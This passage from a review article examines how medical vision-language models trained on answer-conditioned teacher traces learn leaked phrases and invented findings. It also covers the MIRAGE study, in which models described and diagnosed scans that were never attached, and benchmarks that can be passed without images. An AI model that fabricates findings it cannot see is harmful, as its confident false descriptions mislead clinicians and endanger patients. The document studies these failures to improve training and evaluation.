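It is also unclear how often the phrase caused the wrong answer. The student may already have been likely to choose the wrong disease, in which case the phrase and the final diagnosis both reflect the same guess. Changing the disease named in the phrase while keeping the case description the same would help to separate these possibilities. Bhowal and colleagues took a similar approach when they altered details in the reasoning of medical image models.

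### What the filter removes

The filter uses a regular expression, a search pattern, to find and delete wordings such as "ground truth is X". The student trained on the filtered traces produced the phrase in only 3 of 2,000 replies. Its accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 17.2% for the student trained on unfiltered traces.

That is a gain of 47 cases. The filtered student got 48 more right among cases where the unfiltered student had named a wrong ground truth and 19 more where the unfiltered student had used no such phrase, but 20 fewer where the unfiltered student had named the right disease. The overall gain is statistically significant across the test cases, but Singh and colleagues trained each student only once, so some of this small difference could come from chance variation between training runs.

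Accuracy on this test is also a weak measure of diagnostic reasoning. A standard word-matching search, which finds the most similar stored case and returns its diagnosis, scored 39.4%, twice the best model's score. Reports of the same rare disease tend to share unusual symptoms, syndrome names and genetic markers, which are enough to identify it. The filtered student's lead over the teacher likewise depended on how many training cases it had seen for each disease. The teacher was 1.6 points ahead on the quarter of diseases with the fewest training cases (median 7), while the student was 12.1 points ahead on the quarter with the most (median 59).

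The pattern catches only one family of phrases, so 33.9% is a lower bound on how often the student referred to a supposedly known answer. A bigger limitation is that the filter leaves the rest of the trace unchanged. The teacher already had the diagnosis when it selected which symptoms to mention and which alternatives to dismiss, and deleting a few words doesn't change that selection. Lee and colleagues likewise recovered much, but not all, of the accuracy lost in mathematics by deleting the line that first stated the answer.

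The filtered student's style may reflect what filtering did not remove. It used 2.1 expressions of uncertainty per reply, compared with 4.1 for the teacher working without the diagnosis, and corrected itself about half as often. Kim and colleagues similarly found that a model expresses much less doubt when shown a full solution to a mathematics problem. The unfiltered student hedged more than either, with 4.5 expressions per reply. Singh and colleagues suggest that it was disputing its own supposed ground truth, and that deleting the phrase also removed this hedging.

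Singh and colleagues' experiment shows that a student can copy a leaked phrase and that removing the phrase probably helps. It can't show whether seeing the diagnosis made the rest of the teacher's reasoning worse, because they didn't train a student on traces that the same teacher wrote without seeing the diagnosis. That comparison would be hard to make here because the teacher diagnosed only 15.5% of the test cases correctly by itself. At that rate, one attempt at each of the 18,388 training cases might yield fewer than 3,000 correct traces, mostly for the easier diseases.

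### Traces that never mention a ground truth

A teacher model's explanations can show in other ways that it was given the answer. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model explain the diagnoses of patients admitted through an emergency department. They gave it the correct diagnoses and each patient's record at admission, which included radiologists' findings as text. They told it to work through the findings before reaching each diagnosis and to use only findings in the record. They had also removed diagnoses that another model judged to have no support in the record.

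One trace, about a 45-year-old man who had trouble swallowing after radiation therapy, includes the sentence "The diagnosis CA THYROID refers to his known history of thyroid cancer." The teacher was interpreting a label it had been given, but a filter that searches for "ground truth" would keep the sentence. Another trace diagnoses heart failure and anaemia after discussing only the patient's breathlessness and chronic lung disease. It cites no heart scan or haemoglobin level, and the reviewers unanimously rated it incorrect. No phrase filter could repair this trace, because the evidence is missing.

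A clinician reviewed the traces for 1,000 hospital visits and judged 76% acceptable, but fewer than a third fully sound. A common fault was presenting a long-standing condition as the reason for the visit. One patient with cirrhosis arrived confused because of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, but the model gave cirrhosis as the main problem. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute this partly to the format of the records, which mix past conditions with current ones, so knowledge of the answer can't explain all the faults.

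They also trained students with and without the traces and scored the students by F1, which combines the share of predicted diagnoses that are correct with the share of correct diagnoses that the model finds. A two-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.434 when trained on the diagnoses alone and 0.287 when trained to write a trace first. For a four-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.446 and 0.434. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that a trace is harder to learn than a bare answer, but less so for larger models. The comparison did not include traces written without knowledge of the answer, so the lower scores could come from having to write any trace at all. They nevertheless state in their documentation that nobody should use these traces to train models to reason.

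### More false steps from a teacher that mostly worked unaided

Medical explanations can also become less reliable when the teacher rarely sees the answer. In the audit by Jiang and colleagues, the teacher saw the correct option only after five wrong attempts in a row. It wrote more than 95% of its traces without seeing the answer, and these traces caused most of the harm.

The audit is therefore poor evidence that answer-conditioning is the main cause of false medical explanations. It shows that ordinary training on a stronger model's traces can produce them without it. A student trained on answer-conditioned traces might have made some of its false claims anyway, and only a comparison with a matched student trained on answer-blind traces could show how many. Jiang and colleagues, like Singh and colleagues, trained on text rather than images, so neither study measures how often a model invents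 a finding on a scan.

For the audit, Jiang and colleagues took one reply to each of 1,273 test questions and split it into steps. A judge model, Kimi-K2.6, saw the question, the correct option and a single step, and labelled the step correct, erroneous or uncertain. Its instructions were to ignore tone and confidence and consider only the facts. The error rate leaves out the uncertain steps:

error rate = erroneous steps / (erroneous steps + correct steps).

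Before training, 3,117 of the student's 10,198 steps were erroneous (30.6%), compared with 4,113 of 8,171 afterwards (50.3%). The trained student wrote shorter explanations, with 43% fewer correct steps and 32% more erroneous ones.

Over the same period the student's confidence in its answers became more accurate. One measure of this is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

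ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 80% of them are correct, that group has a gap of 0.10. Training reduced the student's average gap from 0.096 to 0.034. A user who looked only at the chosen option and the model's confidence would have seen a better model, while a user who read the explanation would have met more false claims.

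The two results are compatible because choosing an option requires much less knowledge than explaining it. When the most common of 64 answers was taken as the model's result, training corrected 159 wrong results and made 40 correct ones wrong. In 123 of the 159, the correct option was already the second most common answer before training, so a modest shift in probability was enough to put it first. An explanation makes many claims about symptoms, mechanisms and alternative diagnoses, and choosing the correct option confirms few of them.

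The teacher's explanations had an error rate of 17.3%, far below the student's, so the student added errors of its own. Jiang and colleagues argue that it learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each claim right. Their other experiments mostly support this. Training on explanations from a weaker teacher raised the student's error rate less, to 41.1%. A student with 32 billion parameters, which presumably started with more medical knowledge, went from 22.8% to 30.6%. The exception was Mistral-7B, whose error rate fell from 56.5% to 49.1%, perhaps because it had so much basic medicine left to learn.

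The size of the effect depends on the judge. With GLM-4-32B as the judge, the error rate rose from 9.7% to 17.3%, so 50.3% should not be taken as the true share of false steps. Showing the judge the correct option might also have led it to penalize steps that merely considered another diagnosis. When Jiang and colleagues hid the correct option on 500 questions, the overall error rate still rose from 28.8% to 46.2%. Hiding it made a larger difference for steps that proposed or weighed diagnoses. Their error rate had risen from 31.1% to 61.8% in the main audit, but now rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, and the increase was no longer statistically significant.

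## Training pipelines that show the teacher the diagnosis or the lesion

The teacher in Singh and colleagues' experiment worked from written case reports, so it could copy a patient's symptoms from its prompt. A teacher that explains a scan has to find the evidence in the image, and even large models do this badly. In *LocAnyMed*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to draw boxes around organs, lesions and other targets in medical images. It achieved an F1 score of 30.24%, with a box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. Wang and colleagues then had the same model write explanations to train their own system, giving it a close-up of each target.

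A teacher model that is shown the lesion or the diagnosis doesn't have to find it unaided, which it would mostly fail to do. But it can then also describe signs that it can't detect in the image.

### From a typical sign to an invented one

Air bronchograms are a sign of pneumonia on a chest X-ray. The smaller airways are normally invisible on an X-ray, but when the lung around them fills with fluid or pus, they show up as dark branching lines. Medical texts mention the sign alongside pneumonia so often that a language model can connect the two without an image. A teacher model that has the diagnosis in its prompt, and can't tell from the image whether the lines are there, is likely to report them anyway. The student model then learns to report the sign whenever it predicts pneumonia.

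Some made-up numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose that air bronchograms are visible in 30% of pneumonias and 5% of other X-rays, but that teachers mention them in 80% of pneumonia traces and 5% of the others. A student reduces its training loss by matching how often the sign appears in the traces for images that look alike to it. If the student can't see the sign, and the rest of the X-ray leads it to put the probability of pneumonia at 0.7, it will state the sign with probability

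0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.575.

The sign is visible in only 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 22.5% of such X-rays. The student can't detect it, so its mentions are no more accurate than chance, and 77.5% of them are false. The student therefore falsely reports air bronchograms in 0.575 × 0.775, or about 45%, of these X-rays.

Perfectly accurate teachers would lower this figure to about 17%, not to zero. If teachers mentioned the sign only where it was visible, the student would still state it in 22.5% of these X-rays and be wrong in 77.5% of those cases. These errors come from the student's poor ability to recognize the sign in an image, the same fault that Zhang and colleagues observed when a model without access to the picture described the poles of two magnets. The rise from 17% to 45% comes from teachers mentioning the sign where it was not visible.

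Improving the student's ability to read images would not stop it from filling in the sign. In 70 of every 100 pneumonias, the sign is not visible. If the teachers mention it in every pneumonia where it is visible, they must also mention it in 50 of those 70. A student that identifies pneumonia with certainty and detects that the sign is missing therefore still learns to report it with probability 50/70, or about 0.71.

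The invented sign also affects the diagnosis, because the rest of the reply builds on it. Among the training traces for X-rays like this one, 97% of those that mention air bronchograms end in pneumonia (0.56/0.575), compared with 33% of those that don't (0.14/0.425). The student initially gives pneumonia a 70% probability. That rises to nearly 100% if it writes the sign and falls below 50% if it happens to leave the sign out, although the image is the same.

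All of this depends on the gap between the 80% of pneumonia traces that mention the sign and the 30% of pneumonias that show it. There would be no gap if the teacher used the diagnosis to examine the image more closely and mentioned only what it found. Developers could estimate the gap for their own teacher by having radiologists read a sample of the images it explained.

### When the label is wrong

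The example assumes that the diagnosis is correct. *MedXIAOHE* (ByteDance XiaoHe Medical AI, 2026), a technical report on ByteDance's medical vision-language model, describes the annotations in public image collections as "often noisy or limited to binary classification tags", such as "Pneumonia: Positive".

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 X-rays labeled as pneumonia actually show something else. At the rates above, a teacher that relies on the label will describe air bronchograms in about 80 of those 100, compared with 5 if the labels were correct. A filter that compares the final answer with the label will pass all of these traces, because the teacher copied its answer from the label.

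An answer-blind teacher does less damage here. If it reads one of the 100 mislabeled X-rays correctly, its answer conflicts with the label and the filter discards the trace. The developer loses a good example, but the student isn't trained on a false explanation. A bad trace survives only when the teacher independently reaches the same wrong answer that the label records.

Missing annotations cause the opposite problem. In LocAnyMed, 4,999 of the 20,000 traces explain why a target is absent, and GPT-5.5 writes them from a prompt in which the target is already labeled absent. If the original annotators overlooked a small lesion, the teacher has to describe visible evidence that it is absent.

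*MedXIAOHE* describes one procedure that could catch labels that don't fit the image. The pipeline turns doctors' annotations into questions, has a medical model answer each question several times, and compares the answers with the annotation. If every answer disagrees, it samples more answers or sends the case to a physician. The model will also disagree with correct labels on hard cases. The paper describes this step for its question-answer data but not for its reasoning traces.

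### What the teacher sees

Some pipelines give the teacher model the diagnosis, some give it the lesion's location, and some give it both. A diagnosis can influence how the teacher describes the whole image, whereas a teacher given only a location still has to describe what is there, so it should be less likely to invent findings.

One part of *MedXIAOHE* relies almost entirely on how a disease is expected to look. To turn sparse labels into full captions, the team give a language model a list of attributes, such as the finding, its severity and the side of the body, and tell it to write as a senior radiologist and "describe the visual appearance of the findings". Where the list contains little more than a diagnosis, the appearance has to come from what the model learned about the disease in training. Human annotators review the results, an important safeguard because the student trains on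 such captions before it learns to write reasoning traces.

The team generate the traces with a method they call Reverse Structured CoT (chain of thought), which they use for difficult, open-ended tasks where attempts made without seeing the answer often fail. The teacher gets an image caption meant to contain few hallucinations, then reasons from it in four stages: understanding the question, observing, reasoning and concluding. The team don't state outright whether the teacher's prompt includes the answer, but the word "reverse" and their requirement that the reasoning avoid "premature reliance on the ground-truth answer" suggest that it does.

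Writing the caption first is a sensible precaution. If the captioning model hasn't seen the answer, and the teacher cites only findings from the caption, then the answer can't introduce new findings. But if the caption leaves out the decisive sign, the teacher has to justify the answer without evidence and may supply the evidence itself.

Dukre, Kolli and colleagues (2026) found in *Think Before You Locate* that captions leave out what matters. They built MedChain, a set of 182,573 traces for questions about sequences of medical images, such as what changed between two CT scans. The answer to each question is a box around the target. The medical model FlemingVL-38B wrote first drafts, but these described the images separately and rarely compared them. The researchers therefore had a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, look at the images again and write the final traces. They gave both models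 the correct box for each question.

A teacher that is shown a box can still speculate about what is inside it. In one published example, the trained student compares two brain MRI slices and locates a dark area that appears only in the second. The question asked only where the difference was, but the student adds that it is "likely tumor progression or a new cystic change". Since the answer is a box, scoring it doesn't test whether this interpretation is right.

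In *VITAL*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave their teacher, GPT-5.4, both the name and the location of the target in each image. They used two public collections in which annotators had outlined organs, tumours and other structures. For each image, they shaded the target in translucent red, outlined it in yellow, and named it in the prompt. The student saw only the plain image. The resulting dataset has 61,411 examples from nine types of imaging.

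The red colouring shows the teacher exactly where to look, but it also changes the appearance of the region the teacher has to describe, making texture and brightness harder to judge. About 5,400 of the examples come from endoscopy, skin, eye and pathology images, where colour can be evidence.

LocAnyMed avoids the tint by using a close-up. GPT-5.5 received the whole image, a crop around the true box, the type of imaging, the target's category and whether the target was present. It then wrote 20 to 45 words about the target's appearance, position or surroundings. But the crop may show the teacher real details that are too small for the student to make out in the full image. The trace is then true, but the student, like the one in the pneumonia example, can learn only that such details usually accompany such targets.

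| Pipeline | What the teacher sees | What it has to write | Control over the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse traces in *MedXIAOHE* | A caption of the image and, apparently, the answer | Reasoning in four stages, without hindsight | Six automatic quality checks |
| VITAL, by Li, Liang and colleagues | The image with the target coloured in, the target's name and the question | One to four steps, as if from the plain image | Six automatic checks and a human audit of 5% |
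| MedChain, by Dukre and colleagues | The images, the question and the correct box | A short explanation that never mentions the box | Automatic filters, and one expert's audit of 2,000 traces |
| LocAnyMed, by Wang and colleagues | The image, a close-up of the target, its category and whether it is present | 20 to 45 words on the visible evidence | The correct box goes in unchanged after the trace |

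### Writing as if the answer were unknown

Wang and colleagues withheld the question and the box coordinates from GPT-5.5, so it could not copy them. The other three pipelines rely on instructing the teacher to write its trace as if it had not seen the diagnosis or the lesion. Peng and colleagues found that an instruction of this kind did little to reduce the answer's influence on text explanations, and teachers do not always follow such instructions.

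Li, Liang and colleagues tested three candidate teachers on 2,000 examples and forbade any mention of masks, overlays, highlighted areas or ground truth. GPT-5.4 used a forbidden term in 9.45% of its outputs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 12.15% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 35.10%. A medical annotator also judged whether each answer named or located the target correctly. Although all three models had the target's name in the prompt and its outline on the image, GPT-5.4 was right in only 89.35% of cases, Claude in 66.60% and Gemini in 37.85%.

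In the full pipeline, a program rejected any trace that contained one of 30 forbidden terms and had the teacher try again, up to four times. People then read a random 5% of the finished set, about 3,000 traces, and found leaks in fewer than 0.3% of them.

One published example from MedChain may show a leak reaching the trained student. Dukre and colleagues told both teachers not to mention that they had been given the box. Yet the student, looking for a set of teeth in a dental X-ray, writes that "the boxed area captures the complete dental arcade" before it has given any box. The question's two images are a cut-out of the teeth and the plain X-ray, and neither is described as having a box on it. The phrase resembles the "ground truth is X" that Singh and colleagues' student picked up from its teacher. This is a single example, though, and the student may have learned the wording from other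 MedChain questions, some of which mark a region with a red box.

MedChain's final teacher was also instructed to "behave as if you do not know the answer yet" and to include one or two questions or corrections to itself. The student reproduces this style. It raises and rejects the possibilities that a new dark area is just a shift between the two images and that a bright line in the aorta is calcification. Because the teacher is given the correct box, its doubts can only lead back to that box, unlike the doubts in Kim and colleagues' unaided mathematics traces. Training on such traces gives a student many examples of objections, but none in which the objection shows that the known answer was wrong. A clinician who reads the student's self-questioning as a sign of careful checking may trust the student too much.

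### What the checks can catch

The automatic checks in VITAL mostly concern form. They test whether the output is valid, has the right number of steps, avoids forbidden terms, and describes positions relative to the image rather than the patient. Another step standardizes the wording of the answers.

Only one check deals with medical content. If the target is a normal organ, the program rejects traces with words such as "lesion", "mass" or "calcification". This should remove many traces that invent disease, but it can also remove accurate ones, since an annotator may have outlined a liver without marking the tumour in it. A false statement about an organ's texture or border passes because it contains none of these words.

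The six checks in *MedXIAOHE* examine the reasoning more closely, covering hindsight, logic, instruction following, consistency with the answer, authentic thinking and overall consistency. A trace that cites air bronchograms typical of the diagnosis but not visible in the image could satisfy all six, since it is logical, consistent and leads to the right answer. The comparison with the image has to happen earlier, when the caption is written. For its general caption data, the team used errors found by human annotators to train a model that scores captions on anatomical location, accuracy of shape and strictness about evidence.

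MedChain's automatic filters discard a trace if its format is wrong, its quality score is too low, or its final box differs from the annotated one. A teacher that can copy the annotated box passes the last test easily. If the annotator put the box in the wrong place, the filters discard traces that place it correctly.

The human audit of MedChain is more informative. A medical expert checked 2,000 traces for clinical plausibility and for agreement with the images, task and target, and accepted 1,965 (98.25%). The other 35 had correct boxes but minor to moderate errors in their reasoning. If the sample was typical, the whole set contains about 3,200 such traces.

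A rate this low counts against the idea that showing the teacher the answer makes it invent findings in most traces. The clinician who reviewed EarlyDx's text-only traces judged only 76% acceptable, but the two audits used different standards. The MedChain figure should also be treated with caution, because Dukre and colleagues don't give the expert's specialty, and they report no second reader or breakdown of the errors. Plausibility is a poor test for invented signs, since a sign that the teacher fills in from the diagnosis will be plausible even if it isn't in the image. Only the comparison with the images could expose such a sign, and that requires the expert to look for each stated sign across ten types of imaging.

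### What the ablations isolate

An ablation removes one part of a system to measure what it contributes. The available ablations for these pipelines mainly measure whether training on traces is better than training on answers alone.

Li, Liang and colleagues made the comparison with two versions of the same model. In the main version, the student reasons in hidden states (lists of numbers inside the model) and writes only the answer. During training, a second language model has to reconstruct the teacher's trace from these states, and a further training signal ties the states to features of the outlined region. They trained the other version to write the traces as text. The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out images from the two source collections, on yes-or-no and similar questions from VQA-RAD, a public radiology set, and on a private set of brain scans.

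| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Source collections | VQA-RAD | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.97 | 67.63 | 52.60 |
| Answers only | 45.47 | 58.31 | 56.60 |
| Traces written out as text | 67.87 | 62.53 | 54.10 |
| Hidden states with region features, no traces | 67.79 | 71.62 | 70.60 |
| Hidden states with region features and traces | 81.08 | 74.28 | 80.50 |

Training the student to write out the traces raised accuracy by 22.4 points over training on answers alone on the datasets the traces came from. It lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on the brain scans, and on VQA-RAD it left the student worse than before any training. Li, Liang and colleagues suggest that the student overfitted to the wording of the traces. Judging from the pneumonia example, we would expect these drops if the student had learned which phrases go with which targets, but ordinary overfitting to a narrow set of questions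 could also cause them.

In the last two rows, where the student didn't have to write the traces, the same traces added between 2.7 and 13.3 points. They evidently contain useful information even though the teacher saw the answer. None of the rows shows how accurate the student's written explanations are.

In *LiteMedCoT-VL*, Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026) also report that a teacher's explanations improved a student's accuracy. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters explained about 152,600 training questions, and adding these explanations raised a two-billion-parameter student from 60.5% to 64.9% on PMC-VQA, a multiple-choice test on figures from medical papers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model relies on image content, but they tested this by removing the images from untrained models only, so their result can't show whether the explanations made the student use the image more or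 less.

Dukre and colleagues compared a student trained on MedChain traces with one trained on boxes alone. They scored each predicted box by dividing the area it shared with the true box by the total area the two covered. The traces raised the average score from 71.39 to 74.96 out of 100. The gain was about 15 points on questions about what had changed between two images and 6.5 points on following a structure through successive slices. On three other tasks, including matching the same lesion in two views, the traces lowered the score by 2 to 3 points.

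The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two training runs also differed in batch size and in how the researchers chose the final version of each model. The student trained on boxes alone was unusually weak at finding changes. An earlier model, also trained without traces, scored about 17 points higher on those questions, so the traces may have made up for a poor baseline.

Dukre and colleagues recognized that a student could learn to write a plausible trace and locate the target without using it. To test for this, they made the trained student answer without a trace, which lowered its average score by 2.9 points, and with a trace from a different kind of task, which lowered it by 12.2 points. The trace therefore does influence the predicted box, but swapping in a trace about the wrong task is a crude test, because that trace could lower the score simply by being out of place.

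The averages hide the results for questions about changes between two unaligned images. Training on traces raised the score on these questions by 14.7 points, but removing the trace at test time lowered it by only 0.4 points, and substituting an irrelevant trace lowered it by 1.1. The student's answers to these questions therefore hardly depended on the findings it wrote down. The traces may have taught the student what to look for during training, after which it no longer needed them.

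Unlike Lee, Lee and colleagues' experiment in mathematics, none of these comparisons varies only whether the teacher sees the answer. For a future version of MedChain, Dukre and colleagues suggest having the teacher write traces without seeing the answer, then filtering them for correctness. They showed the teacher the box because a teacher without it might justify the wrong region, and so teach the student to argue fluently for wrong answers.

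A filter would remove most of those traces, but it might leave few behind. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller relative of MedChain's main teacher, drew a box that overlapped the true one by at least half on no more than 7.6% of the test questions. A controlled experiment would have a related problem if it included only images that the teacher explained correctly both ways. Most of those images would be easy ones, where the teacher has the least need to fill anything in, so the experiment could underestimate the harm on hard images.

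### A case in which the label made little difference

Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that showing a teacher the label can be fairly harmless. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied whether a picture is persuasive for a given message, such as "Make coffee at home". They gave four vision-language models the picture, the message and the human raters' verdict, and asked them to explain the verdict. The explanations were 91.6% similar to independently generated ones, as measured by SBERT, a program that compares texts by converting them into lists of numbers.

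Students trained on the label-conditioned explanations were about as accurate as students trained on labels alone, and image evidence supported their explanations better than before training. However, their decisions responded somewhat less to changes in the evidence they cited. In medical imaging terms, the students invented less evidence, but more of the evidence they described may have had no effect on their decisions.

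This result may not carry over to medicine, partly because the teacher learns so little from a persuasion label. There are only two possible labels, and the researchers kept only pictures on which at least 75% of the raters' votes agreed. By Bayes' rule, if the teacher considers both labels equally likely, learning the correct one can at most double the probability that it writes any given explanation. That probability could rise twentyfold if the teacher were given a diagnosis it would seldom reach unaided.

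The evidence is also easier to see in these pictures than in X-rays. A picture about making coffee at home may contain a coffee machine, which a vision-language model can recognize with or without the label. The model's task is to judge what the machine contributes to the message, and Lee, Kim and colleagues note that many different explanations of the same picture can be valid. But there is a right answer to whether air bronchograms are visible on an X-ray, and a teacher model that can't detect them has to guess.

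Overall similarity can also miss such errors, as word overlap did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Two explanations of a chest X-ray could have nearly identical text but disagree on whether air bronchograms are present or which lung is affected.

Some prompts in the persuasion study requested evidence against persuasiveness as well as for it, so the training explanations included the pictures' weaknesses. This approach could still be useful in medicine, where the teacher could list expected signs of a diagnosis that it doesn't find. In the pneumonia example, it would report air bronchograms as missing in the 70% of cases that lack them, provided it could detect their absence.

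## Models that describe scans they were never shown

The papers on MedChain and VITAL disclose what the teacher model had in its prompt. Developers of commercial models rarely disclose such details, so outside researchers have to study the models' behaviour instead. One simple test is to ask about a scan without attaching it. Any visual finding in the reply is then invented, and researchers don't need a radiologist to confirm that.

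### Two hundred questions without pictures

In March 2026, researchers at Stanford University published MIRAGE, which tested models with 200 open-ended questions about images in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs, tissue slides, number plates and paintings. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent each question as plain text, without an image or any mention that one was missing. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

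Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all described images that did not exist. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 reported kidney, citing its filtering units and tubules, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle with branching fibres. Gemini 3 Pro reported ninety-eight people in a missing photograph of a crowd.

The Stanford researchers call such a reply a mirage. They had GPT-5 read each reply and flag any that mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies without a flag. Telling the models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data", a common instruction in benchmark tests, raised the rate for every model but one. The models mentioned missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than when programs called them directly, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that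 difference.

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 4,751 benchmark questions and five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Without the image, the models on average gave a substantive answer to 48% of questions about radiology images from VQA-RAD, declined 36% and returned nothing for the other 16%. On MicroVQA, a multiple-choice test on microscope images, they answered 86% and almost never declined. GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of all the questions, so the results are weak evidence about that model.

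Ahmed and colleagues also compared human labels on 420 replies with labels from MIRAGE's judging method, run with a smaller judge model. The judge's labels gave a mirage rate of 49.0%, compared with 24.6% from the human labels. Most of the excess came from questions paired with a wrong image, where the judge often failed to credit a model for describing what the image showed. On blank images, the closest match to MIRAGE's missing images, the judge's labels agreed well with the human labels.

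### Invented diagnoses

The Stanford researchers then tested which diseases a model invents by asking Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a skin mole, a heart tracing (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image, 200 times each. They told the model that one image was attached, but attached none. The invented diagnoses leaned towards serious disease, including conditions needing urgent follow-up. In a separate reply to one of the 200 questions, the same model named the MRI sequence it was supposedly reading and reported a large stroke on the left side of the brain.

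The prompt may explain part of this lean toward disease, since asking for a "final diagnosis" encourages a model to name one. Mirages also don't always point to disease. When the researchers asked GPT-5 whether a missing chest X-ray had any abnormal findings, it wrote a structured report describing clear lungs and a normal heart.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest why disease would be common in these descriptions. Images enter medical collections because they show something worth recording, and people ask questions about them for the same reason. A model that fills in the most likely image for a question will therefore tend to fill in an abnormal one. The student in the pneumonia example filled in air bronchograms in much the same way, because they usually accompanied the diagnosis.

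### Benchmark scores without the images

MIRAGE also measured how much of a model's benchmark score survives when the images are missing:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

The researchers calculated this score for four models on six benchmarks. According to *科研与技术前沿模型架构* (2026), a blog commentary on the study, the scores ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the high end.

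These scores are not corrected for guessing. MIRAGE's version of VQA-RAD has 430 yes-or-no questions, and random guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scored 75% with the images would therefore keep two thirds of that accuracy if it guessed at random without them.

Images matter more for some questions than others. In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, the five models averaged 12% without images and 89% with them on questions about scanned documents. On VQA-RAD, which here included open-ended questions, they averaged 31% without images and 67% with them. Images added almost nothing on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level multiple-choice medical questions, where the averages were 41% and 43%.

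The Stanford researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. The training data contained no reasoning traces. On the benchmark's private test set, the model outscored the radiologists and every frontier image model in the comparison. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training is unlikely to have included the questions. During fine-tuning, it must have learned regularities in how the questions and options are written, which the radiologists had no chance to learn from 100,000 examples.

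### Telling the model to guess

When the Stanford researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess, it answered less accurately than when they removed the image without telling it. This happened on all three benchmarks they tried. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge, the model did better without the warning in 23 and worse in 5.

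They conclude that a model behaving as though an image exists uses patterns that it doesn't use when deliberately guessing. If so, benchmark designers who tell a model to guess in order to find questions it can answer without the image will miss some. However, the added sentence also asked the model to write a reason for its choice, so the two prompts differed in more than the warning. Some of the patterns may come from the benchmarks themselves, since Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA when the prompt named the benchmark.

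### B-Clean

The researchers' remedy, B-Clean, removes questions that models can answer without the images. It first runs every model under comparison on the whole benchmark without images and drops any question that at least one model answers correctly. It then runs all the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. An optional step trains a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and also drops any questions that model answers correctly.

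B-Clean removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74.3% in MedXpertQA and 75.3% in MMMU-Pro when run with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro and without the optional step. The table shows percentage accuracy on the two medical benchmarks. The second column is calculated from the number of questions each model answered correctly without images.

| Benchmark and model | All questions, with images | All questions, no images | Remaining questions, with images |
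|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA, GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 52.3 |

All six accuracies without images are well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the question text must contain substantial clues to the answers. But Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half its accuracy here, below the 60% minimum in the blog commentary, perhaps because the two analyses used different runs.

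The share of questions removed is a poor measure of how many are flawed. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − (4/5)³, or 49%, of the questions, and B-Clean would remove those questions. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their five models, and it flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would have led it to flag 69.9%, but the models sometimes declined to answer. The rule flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare except on yes-or-no questions.

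The low scores on the remaining questions also need careful interpretation. B-Clean keeps only questions that all the models got wrong without the image, which favours questions whose wording suggests a wrong option. A model that relies partly on wording can then do worse than chance, as GPT-5.1 did on MicroVQA. The Stanford researchers advise using the scores only to compare the models in the evaluation. But the ranking changes they report on MedXpertQA and MMMU-Pro come from gaps of one or two points over about 500 questions, which could easily be due to chance.

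### The same answer with contradictory descriptions

A few months earlier, in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) had tested four models on 60 questions from an Italian state examination for doctors, selected because they explicitly required an image. They asked each question with the real image and with a blank placeholder, ten times per model.

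| Model | Real images | Blank images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0 | 79.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7 | 81.3 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 55.3 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8 | 77.2 | 5.6 |

Felizzi and colleagues read GPT-4o's large drop as the strongest sign of visual grounding, though they note that it came largely from refusals to answer. Refusing is the right response to a blank image, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on a real one.

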